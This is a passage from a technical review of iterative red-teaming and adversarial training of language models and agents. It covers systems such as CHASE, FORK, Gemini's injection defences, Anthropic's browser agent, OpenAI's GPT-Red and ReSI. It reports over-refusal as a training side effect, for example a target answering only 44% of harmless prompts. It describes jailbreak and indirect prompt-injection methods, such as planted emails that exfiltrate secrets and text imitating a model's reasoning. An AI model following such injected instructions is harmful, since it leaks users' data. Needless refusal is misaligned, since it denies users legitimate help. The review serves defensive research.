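The researchers tested each target with five outside attacks on two sets of 100 harmful requests. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer. The table averages the two sets.

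| StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites its prompt after each refusal) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP (searches a tree of rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN (mutates and selects prompts) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
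| Average | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The average fell to 43%, then 66%, then 76% below its starting value, so the three cycles gained 43, 23 and 10 percentage points. The researchers take the shrinking gains as a sign that the contest is converging, which is partly true, but later cycles also had less left to remove. The first cycle removed 43% of the score it started from, the second 40% and the third 29%. Against PAIR, the most successful attack throughout, the second cycle gained as much as the first.

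After the first cycle, the target's score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and it answered only 44% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Ma and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of those prompts before any extra training. The CHASE target did worst on harmless questions set in games or fiction, answering 8%. It refused none of 100 ordinary questions, but these came from the same collection as the helpful answers in its training data. The researchers report these losses only for the first cycle's target, so the later gains may have come with larger ones.

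### More answers, less harm in each

The attacker's own results seem to contradict the target's improvement. The quality scores below grade the answers it drew from the target.

| CHASE attacker | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (share of attacks not refused) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Convincingness of those answers, out of 5 | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Specificity of those answers, out of 5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
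| StrongREJECT score | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The ASR can rise while the StrongREJECT score falls because the ASR counts every answer that isn't a refusal, however vague. The StrongREJECT score is the ASR multiplied by the average harmfulness of those answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.51 × 0.92 ≈ 0.47 in the first cycle and 0.76 × 0.29 ≈ 0.22 in the third. The attacker got an answer about 1.5 times as often in the third cycle, but the answers were on average less than a third as harmful.

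The StrongREJECT score is the better measure of risk, since risk depends on whether someone gets usable help. On JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of requests, the attacker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and then stayed there, so the third cycle brought no gain against the loop's own attacker on that set. Because the score is an average, it can't distinguish a target that gives everyone a vague answer from one that gives a few people complete instructions, which is much worse. A developer would also want to know the share of answers that provide real help.

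The reason the ASR rose is also unclear. The researchers think the attacker could no longer get past the target while keeping the original request intact. The judge may also have counted some refusals as answers, because the target's training rewarded refusals that went on to offer safe information. A person would need to read a sample of the answers to find out.

### Why testing only against the current opponent misleads

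The CHASE attacker's figures are as ambiguous as any results on fresh attacks. Researchers who evolve competing robots have the same problem. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, a study of simulated predators and prey, Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out that a predator's score can rise because the predator improved or because the prey got worse.

The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators answer with D, which beats C. If B beats D, the prey return to B and the predators return to A. Each switch improved a side's results against its current opponent, but both sides ended where they began. In a red-teaming loop, a target could learn to resist fictional framing, lose that resistance while training on other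 attacks, and have to learn it again. Simione and Nolfi therefore distinguish between progress against current opponents, past opponents and new ones.

A flat curve can also hide progress. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reviews code against an attacker that hides security flaws in it. The attacker's success against the current reviewer stayed at about 0.14, but its success against the original reviewer rose from 0.19 to 0.37, and the reviewer's accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%. They also warn that a reviewer's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so you can't tell from the reward whether the reviewer is getting better.

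Cross-play extends this to every checkpoint. The developer saves each version of the attacker and the target and tests all the pairings. In a table with attackers as rows and targets as columns:

- The diagonal, which pairs each attacker with the target of the same round, is the usual per-round curve.
- A row shows whether newer targets resist the same attacker better, and whether they have forgotten how to resist an old one.
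- A column shows whether newer attackers do better against the same target.
- The cells that pair an old target with a newer attacker show how the target handles attacks that did not exist when it trained.

Diao and colleagues also compared attacker and target checkpoints across rounds for SEAS. Attack success stayed high when both came from the same round, even though newer targets resisted the early attackers far better.

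Cross-play covers only the attackers in the table. *Active Attacks* describes a similar test between red-teaming methods. Its attacks mostly succeeded more than 30% of the time against targets trained on other methods' attacks, while the target trained on Active Attacks blocked the other methods' attacks. A loop using one of those other methods could have low attack success rates throughout its own table and still be vulnerable to attacks like these.

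Summaries of the table can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) criticises ranking strategies by the number of opponents they beat, because a strategy with 499 wins ranks above one with 498 even if the second beats the first. An average ASR can be low even when one attacker works very well, so the worst case should be reported with it.

### FORK: four attackers against five guardrails

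Man and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Oregon, protect an agent, a language model that uses tools such as banking software or a calendar. Their guardrail is a separate model that checks each action before it happens and sends back a message when it rejects one. An explanation in that message can help the agent finish the user's task, but the attacker can also read it and adjust the next attempt.

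The attacker and the guardrail each have a library of written skills, which are instructions on when a rule applies and what to do. Both libraries start empty, and the two sides take turns updating them, four times each. Training uses 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful goal and a harmless one in the same simulated environment, so a guardrail that rejects everything fails half the tasks. The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal and reads every rejection message. A program checks whether the harmful action took effect, so the result does not depend on a model's opinion of an answer. A language model then studies the results and revises the skills.

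Here are the cross-play results on the training tasks. The last column shows how much each attacker update gained against the guardrail it faced.

| Guardrail | Average ASR of all attackers | ASR before and after the attacker's update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | – |
| Original, no learned skills | 51.0% | – |
| After update 1 | 36.5% | 35.9% → 37.5% |
| After update 2 | 32.7% | 31.2% → 35.9% |
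| After update 3 | 32.7–37.5% | 37.5% → 39.1% |
| After update 4 | 32.7–37.5% | – |

The original guardrail, with its handwritten prompt, provided most of the protection before any training, cutting the average ASR by 46 points. The first two updates cut it by another 18 points, and the last two brought no further gain. The attacker still improved against the current guardrail each time, but its three gains could be chance, since one task is worth about 1.5 points and the gains amount to one, three and one extra tasks.

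Cross-play also showed that the second attacker, not the third or fourth, was the most successful against the third updated guardrail. A per-round curve would have missed this, and a developer who tested that guardrail only against the newest attackers would have underestimated its worst case. Man and colleagues chose the guardrail from the second update because it had the lowest average ASR and the lowest worst-case ASR (35.9%). They chose it using the same tasks they had trained on, so these figures can't show how well it works on other tasks.

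They had designed the training to prevent this kind of forgetting. Each side trains against a mixture of up to three past opponents, chosen from the cross-play results to exploit its current weaknesses. When each side trained only against the newest opponent, the ASR on a separate benchmark, FORK-World, rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. They trained each version only once, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

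In FORK-World, a guardrail with no learned skills and a fixed rejection message let through 30.3% of attacks. Letting the untrained guardrail explain its rejections raised this to 39.3%, and training brought it back down to 31.1%, still slightly above the fixed-message rate. The main gain over the fixed message was in usefulness, as the agent completed 68.4% of its harmless tasks under attack, up from 58.6%.

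### What FORK's written skills can't change

FORK never updates any model's weights, so people can read the skills it learns and move them to another model. With the same agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the small guardrail model from training cut the ASR on FORK-World from 31.1% to 22.1%. This 9-point drop is slightly larger than the 8.2-point drop that the learned skills had achieved over the untrained guardrail with explanations.

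But the agent itself is no safer, since 95% of attacks on it still work without the guardrail. The guardrail also depends on a fixed model to understand and apply its instructions, so more rules may not help if the model misjudges a case. In a code-review experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, a reviewer with fixed weights and an evolving skill library reached 60.5% accuracy on unfamiliar software, compared with 64.8% for one with trained weights.

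The attacker has the same limit. FORK's plateau shows that four rounds of improved written advice did not help a fixed attacker model much. An attacker retrained through RL might have kept finding new weaknesses, so the plateau is weak evidence about loops that update weights. Man and colleagues acknowledge that attackers optimised against the finished guardrail may find other failures.

### RvB: a guardrail tested on old attacks

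*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also improves a guardrail by changing its written rules. In each round, an attacker gets up to 30 tries at each harmful request. A model then adds rules against the successful attacks, and the researchers test the new rules on harmless prompts.

Over four rounds, the share of requests for which every attack failed rose from 0% to 45%, so attacks still succeeded on over half of the requests. The average number of tries needed for a successful attack rose from 1.50 to 11.09. That average excludes requests on which the attacker never succeeded, so the attacker's effort rose by even more. Each round also needed more computation as attacks became harder to find, and the estimated cost rose from $1.00 in the first round to $4.31 in the fourth.

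The attacker keeps no memory between rounds, so its skill stays roughly constant. The rising number of tries therefore mostly reflects a better guardrail. The lack of memory also makes it a weaker test than an attacker that learns from earlier rounds.

Huang and colleagues also tested newer guardrails on the successful attacks from earlier rounds, and the guardrails did better with each update. This comparison can detect forgetting. The starting point was low because each set contained only attacks that had beaten the guardrail in use at the time. Testing newer attacks on older guardrails, the other half of a cross-play table, would have shown whether the attacks were getting stronger.

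The guardrail wrongly blocked very few harmless prompts throughout. But Huang and colleagues measured this on the same harmless prompts they had used to check the new rules, so the false positive rate could be higher for ordinary users.

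## OpenAI and Google: retraining deployed agents on automated attacks

FORK's guardrail stopped many attacks on an agent but left the agent itself as easy to trick as before. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI both guard and retrain the agents they offer to the public. Many of the attacks they train on are prompt injections.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. An agent that can send email could do this, and the user may never notice. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, who tries to override rules set by the company that runs the chatbot, such as a ban on revealing a PIN.

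The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text, and current models don't reliably separate instructions from data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that ordinary safety training doesn't solve this, because sending an email is a legitimate request. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. Refusing doesn't help either, because the agent should ignore the planted line and still write the summary.

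Agents keep gaining tools, and attackers change their wording when an attack stops working, so a single round of training on known injections quickly goes out of date.

### Google's Gemini and the attacks that adapted

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini, its main family of language models, since early 2024. In each test, a conversation contains a secret, such as a passport number, and the attacker writes an email or calendar invitation meant to make Gemini send the secret out. The attacker doesn't know the secret or the conversation, so the same text has to work across many conversations. As in FORK, a program rather than a judge model checks the result, in this case by looking for a tool call that contains the secret.

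Shi and colleagues built four kinds of attack:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes an injection and another suggests improvements, based on how likely the target was to comply.
- Beam search adds random characters to a plain instruction and keeps those that make compliance more likely.
- TAP, the tree search that CHASE also faced, needs only the target's replies.
- Linear generation has a model rewrite successful injections for new situations, which quickly yields thousands of them.

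At least one of the first three attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find.

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues first generated varied conversations involving many tools. They then used the first three attacks to find injections that worked and linear generation to produce more. To get an example of the right behaviour for each successful injection, they put a warning after the untrusted text, had the model answer again, and kept the answers that did the user's task and ignored the injection. This resembles Meta's context distillation for Llama 2. They trained the model on these examples with SFT and added RL. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

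The table gives the success rate of the best injection each attack found when it could optimise against the model in question.

| Attack success rate | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email: TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email: actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email: beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar: TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar: actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar: beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

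Shi and colleagues describe an average reduction in attack success rate of about 47%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 53%. Training nearly eliminated the attacks that use random characters, even with the calendar tool, which Gemini had not been trained on. Attacks in ordinary language succeeded much more often, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the natural-language attacks harder to eliminate.

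They had also tried 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The success rate reached 94.6% only after the attacker could optimise against the new model. With the old attacks alone, the problem would have seemed mostly solved, and Shi and colleagues say this would have misled them.

In the calendar test, the warning reduced attack success far more than the training did. With the warning, an adapted TAP attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, and users sometimes want an agent to send their details to someone. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be overfitted to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

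Google reports no general loss of ability after the retraining. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, level with other leading models at the time. That score is weak evidence about whether agents refuse too much, for example by ignoring instructions in a document that the user wants followed. Google's report covers one full round of attacks and retraining, from attacks on Gemini 2.0 to tests on Gemini 2.5. It uses the same attack methods for training and testing, so the results can't show how Gemini 2.5 handles a new method.

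### Anthropic's growing library of attacks

Anthropic makes a browser extension that lets its Claude models click, type and fill in forms. In November 2025 Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to train Claude on prompt injections in simulated web pages, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. The company tested four models with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

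| Attack success rate | Model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The safeguards, mainly classifiers that scan what the agent reads, helped more here than changing the model did. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one of ten attacks got through 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 got through 63% of the time.

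Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) describes the company's training as a continuing loop. When an attack from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers or real-world monitoring beats a current model, Anthropic adds the attack to a library used to train future models and safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the library holds or how often it retrains, so outsiders can't count the rounds of training.

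Anthropic retired its original test after no attack succeeded against three of its newer models. On a harder test, with attacks from professional red-teamers, the success rate was 17.6% against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5, both without other safeguards. Adding the November 2025 safeguards to Opus 4.5 lowered its rate only to 16.7%, although the same generation of safeguards had cut the automated attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The two tests used different settings and graders, but the pattern looks a lot like Google's, with defences that did well against one set of attacks barely affecting a newer one. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with current probes and a classifier that checks each action, but Anthropic already knew about those attacks.

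### Atlas: from a new attack to a new checkpoint

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used RL to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over people outside the company, who can't see it.

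OpenAI chose RL because the harmful tasks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and an attack's success is often clear only at the end. In one case the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

When the attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. One such discovery led OpenAI to send a retrained checkpoint to every Atlas user. Records of the attacks can reveal gaps in monitoring or in the agent's instructions, and OpenAI says it can copy real-world attacks and feed them into the loop. New findings therefore trigger retraining, whereas MART and SEAS ran their rounds on a schedule. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the gain is unknown. It wrote that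 prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### GPT-Red: attacker and targets trained together

OpenAI published much more about its next attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that they trained against a whole group of targets at once. (Wallace was also the first author of the twenty-round reading experiment.) One step of training goes like this:

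1. The system picks a target and a task, such as web research or coding, and a place where the attacker may tamper, such as one search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting simulated private data sent to an outside address, and drafts an injection.
3. It tries drafts on the target, sees what the target does, revises, and submits one.
4. Programs and other models check that the injection changed only what a real outsider could change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
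5. The target continues its task with the injection in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the target earns one for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. RL updates both models.

The reward in step 5 discourages over-refusal better than CHASE's, which paid only for refusals.

In Wallace and colleagues' early runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Beutel and colleagues addressed this problem by rewarding variety, but Wallace and colleagues instead added targets with different strengths, so that the attacker had to learn each one's weaknesses. In one experiment they trained an attacker against nine frozen targets, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. They also report that an attacker trained alone was more prone to collapse and did worse against unfamiliar targets, but they don't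 show the results.

Wallace and colleagues also examined whether the attacker needs to keep learning, using two controlled experiments with a smaller target. In the first, they trained targets against three kinds of attacker: one that was frozen, one that was frozen but could test its drafts, and one that trained along with the target. The attacker that kept training produced the most robust target and the fastest improvement, which supports a claim Ge and colleagues made for MART on weaker evidence. In the second, a form of cross-play, Wallace and colleagues tested later attacker checkpoints against earlier and later targets, and the later attackers did better against nearly all of them. Both results are reported as charts, and the tasks were direct injections, which are simpler than attacks on a working agent.

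OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. OpenAI calls this the largest safety training run documented.

### One attacker per release

The training of GPT-Red is part of a slower loop. OpenAI uses each finished attacker to write injections for training the next public model, then trains a stronger attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the July announcement, dates this practice to GPT-5.3, while the paper dates it to GPT-5.2. Every release since has trained on the output of an early version of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 trained on the output of the finished one.

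OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a recreated public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, failed on the hardest direct-injection test one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier, and failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The first figure concerns the attacker, and it is good evidence that GPT-Red finds weaknesses quickly, since the scenarios differed from those in its training. But GPT-Red could test drafts of its attacks on GPT-5.1, which helps a great deal. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce, and Anthropic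 had said in November that human researchers were consistently better at creative attacks.

A sixfold reduction could be a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, so it doesn't show how safe the model became. In addition, most of OpenAI's direct-injection tests consist of attacks that GPT-Red wrote.

The 0.05% is a success rate per attempt, so it isn't comparable to the 84%, which is a rate per scenario. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed about 5% of the time. More importantly, Sol had trained on GPT-Red's injections. In SEAS, the target learned to resist each attacker it trained on, but the next version of the attacker still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI has published no figure for an attacker retrained against GPT-5.6. The 0.05% mostly shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, though it is still more informative than a score on old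 prompts because GPT-Red can adjust its wording to each new target.

GPT-5.6 did worse on stricter tests reported by Wallace and colleagues. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area and all of the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests, though some of the failures reflect ambiguous tasks or grading errors. By contrast, it resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, after a person corrected one grading error.

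Wallace and colleagues single out one success. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, in which text imitating the target's own reasoning could make the target treat an attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Training largely fixed this weakness, raising the share of these attacks resisted from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI says that general ability and results on tasks built to test for over-refusal did not decline, but it gives no figures. Its older fixed test of resistance to known injections was no longer informative. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, GPT-5.3 Instant already resisted 99.8% of the attacks in that test and Sol resisted 100%.

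### GPT-5.6 against attacks from outside

OpenAI's results are better on direct tests than on the indirect ones it added in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rates for all three models. The table shows these rates alongside results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

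| Attack success rate | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect tests, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

The two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Luna looks safest against OpenAI's own attacker but is by far the weakest against Gray Swan's attacks. The tests differ in their tasks and in how they count successes, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. A likelier reason is that OpenAI's tests come from the same attacker as the training data, so they partly measure how well each model learned that attacker's patterns.

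The benchmark also gives the clearest comparison between releases. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time and against Sol 20.0% of the time. The round that used the finished GPT-Red therefore brought almost no gain on this benchmark, although OpenAI's own tests showed steady improvement from release to release. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic appears to have published the comparison, so it had an interest in the result, but the benchmark is Gray Swan's, and OpenAI uses it too.

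On the benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%. Sol's failures must therefore cluster in certain scenarios, where repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. Another round of training could target those scenarios, provided the developer's own attacker finds them.

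### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continues the GPT-Red approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to OpenAI's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of 18. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score nearly perfectly on them, and at this rate it will soon drop the GPT-Red tests too.

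This time results on the outside test improved too. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Sol had scored 20.0% in the earlier comparison, so the two sets of results evidently used different versions of the benchmark or different settings and aren't directly comparable. The success rate fell about threefold, far less than the eighteenfold drop on OpenAI's own test, though a rate over 15 attempts falls more slowly than a rate per attempt. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may not come from retraining.

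OpenAI has adopted a better test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from the model directly. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets come from an attacker whose output was never used in training. Its multi-turn attackers were also held out and are quite different from those used in training. OpenAI reports improvements on both tests. The attackers still come from OpenAI's own red-teaming, but a model can't pass these tests just by learning the patterns in the attacks it trained on.

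## ReSI: automated search for each round's training recipe

Most of the loops so far, including the training of GPT-Red, retrain the target the same way in every round. In *ReSI* (Recursive Safety Improvement), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, an automated search picks the attacks to train on, the training method, the mixture of data and the settings again for each round (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A fixed rule then determines whether the retrained model replaces the current one.

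Searching is useful because a recipe that suits one model can badly damage another. In *A3*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) applied settings they had hand-tuned for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 12%. An automated agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary examples, but that left little room to fix the safety problem.

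ReSI's agent, GPT-4o, only gives reasons for proposed recipes and picks among prepared options, while ordinary software runs the training and tests and applies the acceptance rule. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give agents more freedom by letting them propose their own training methods and data.

### The three stages of a round

In the first stage, ReSI runs three existing attack methods (DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC) against the current target. They start from the training prompts of WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. GPT-4o grades the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps only attacks whose answer gets a 5.

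The second stage runs cheap pilots. ReSI pairs each attack source with each of three training methods:

- A3-style SFT matches every harmful request with a harmless one of similar form and trains on a suitable answer to each.
- Critic SFT trains the target to write a critique of one of its own answers and then label the answer safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the example critiques.
- Safety GRPO rewards safe answers to harmful requests. An answer to a harmless request earns the reward only if it is safe and also complies in full.

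Each pilot starts from the current target and trains briefly on 512 successful attacks from one source. ReSI then measures the fall in ASR on 128 held-out WildJailbreak requests. Equal samples can understate the value of a source with thousands of attacks, so ReSI may rerun one combination with 2,048 attacks. The best two combinations go on to the third stage, and if no pilot lowers the ASR, the loop ends.

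In the third stage, each shortlisted combination trains on all the successful attacks from its source. If the result fails the acceptance rule, ReSI may revise the recipe up to three times, depending on what went wrong:

- If safety improved too little, it adds a second attack source.
- If the model refuses too many harmless requests, it adds harmless counterparts of the attacks and samples them more often.
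- If the model follows instructions less well, it makes 15% or 20% of the data ordinary examples, or halves the learning rate or the amount of training.

When a version trained by SFT passes, ReSI also continues training it with GRPO. It first drops every prompt on which eight sample answers all earn the same reward, since these provide no training signal for GRPO, as seen earlier with CHASE's target. This removes most easy prompts. If the target handles a prompt correctly 99% of the time, the chance that eight answers include a mistake is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%.

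### The acceptance rule

Let M₀ be the original model, M the current target and M′ a retrained candidate. M′ can replace M only if

- ASR(M′) < ASR(M),
- BC(M′) ≥ BC(M₀) − ε, and
- IF(M′) ≥ IF(M₀) − ε.

BC is benign compliance, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answers in full. IF is instruction following, the share of IFEval instructions that the model follows. The tolerance ε is three percentage points. If several candidates pass, the one with the largest drop in ASR becomes the next target. If none passes, ReSI keeps M and stops. It also stops when it reaches the round limit, which is three by default.

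The first condition compares the candidate with the current model, because each round should add safety. The other two compare it with the original model, so that small losses can't add up over the rounds. The check on benign compliance uses 50 requests, so each request is worth two percentage points. In this invented example, every round's best candidate answers one fewer request than its predecessor.

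| | Harmless requests answered | Loss from previous model | Loss from original | Allowed if compared with previous | Allowed by ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 of 50 (96%) | – | – | – | – |
| Round 1 | 47 (94%) | 2 points | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Round 2 | 46 (92%) | 2 points | 4 points | Yes | No |
| Round 3 | 45 (90%) | 2 points | 6 points | Yes | No |

ReSI has to find a second-round candidate that answers at least 47 requests, or keep the model from round one.

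The sample is small enough that a poor candidate can pass by luck. A candidate that refuses 10% of harmless requests in general would still have about a one-in-four chance of refusing no more than three of the 50, which is enough to pass in this example. ReSI tests many candidates per round, which makes it more likely that some pass by luck. The safety condition is just as weak, since one fewer successful attack out of 128 counts as an improvement.

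The safety condition changes once fewer than 5% of the WildJailbreak attacks work on the current target. ReSI then measures the gain on 50 requests that use H-CoT, an attack that gives the model text written to look like the model's own safety reasoning, and allows the ASR on WildJailbreak to rise by up to two points from the previous model. Because the comparison is with the previous model and not the original, these increases can add up over several rounds, but WildJailbreak becomes the main test again once its ASR reaches 5%, which limits the total increase.

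### A search on Qwen, step by step

Zheng and colleagues describe one search in detail, for the second accepted round of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In pilot runs, the model was trained with critic SFT on one of three sets of attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak was below 1% with all three sets, but the ASR on H-CoT fell to 16% with attacks from JailbreakSkill, compared with 30% for the other two sets.

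ReSI then expanded the winning recipe from 1,022 to 4,092 examples and trained for longer. H-CoT rose to 26%, and instruction following was 92%, below the original's 98%. The model failed the acceptance rule, but a looser recovery rule allowed ReSI to use it as a starting point for GRPO. After 20 GRPO steps, H-CoT was down to 4% and instruction following was back up to 96%, so ReSI accepted the update. After 50 steps, H-CoT was 8%.

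The search was useful here, since simply scaling up the best pilot would have produced a worse model. But 4% and 8% of 50 requests are two and four successes, which is a weak basis for choosing between checkpoints.

### Results on four models

Zheng and colleagues ran ReSI on three models besides Qwen: Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Safin-1, a 35-billion-parameter model from their own laboratory. The table gives ASRs before and after ReSI.

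| ASR | Qwen | Ministral | DeepSeek | Safin-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 11.05% → 0.45% | 85.15% → 2.60% | 35.15% → 0.70% | 2.10% → 0.35% |
| HarmBench | 3.75% → 0% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 0.25% → 0.25% |
| H-CoT | 72% → 4% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 0% | 82% → 6% |
| X-Teaming | 80.50% → 16.98% | 100% → 27.67% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

Some of these rows are better evidence than others. The WildJailbreak test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. Zheng and colleagues call H-CoT an unseen attack, and ReSI never trained on it, but ReSI did use it to choose among candidates, and they acknowledge that the validation and final test requests overlap. ReSI used X-Teaming for neither training nor selection. In this attack, several models plan a conversation of up to seven turns and adapt to the target's replies, with as many as ten plans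 for each harmful goal. The mean ASR across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which is good evidence that the training carried over to an outside attack, although the attack still succeeds on nearly a third of the goals.

As with MART's reward models, a single judge, GPT-4o, verifies the attacks, scores the candidates and grades the final tests. Only a score of 5 counts as a successful attack, the same lenient standard as in MTSA's tests.

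The rule limited over-refusal. Benign compliance rose from 96.0% to 98.8% for Qwen and from 96.4% to 98.4% for DeepSeek, and fell by 2.8 points for each of the other two models. But the rule can't prevent losses in abilities it doesn't cover. Ministral's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 73.4% to 70.1%.

#### Against A3 and MAGIC

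Zheng and colleagues also trained the same models with two other methods, A3 and *MAGIC*. A3 starts from an example of bad behaviour, generates harmful requests that might provoke it along with harmless counterparts, and tunes the data mixture over repeated trials. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a target in turns with GRPO, freezing each while the other learns. Because an ordinary chat model tends to refuse to write attacks, it first fine-tunes the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Wen, He and colleagues prove that the target answers every prompt safely at the equilibrium of this contest, but the proof assumes a target that gives the best possible answer to every prompt, which training can only approximate.

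| | Start | A3 | MAGIC | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: X-Teaming ASR | 80.5% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
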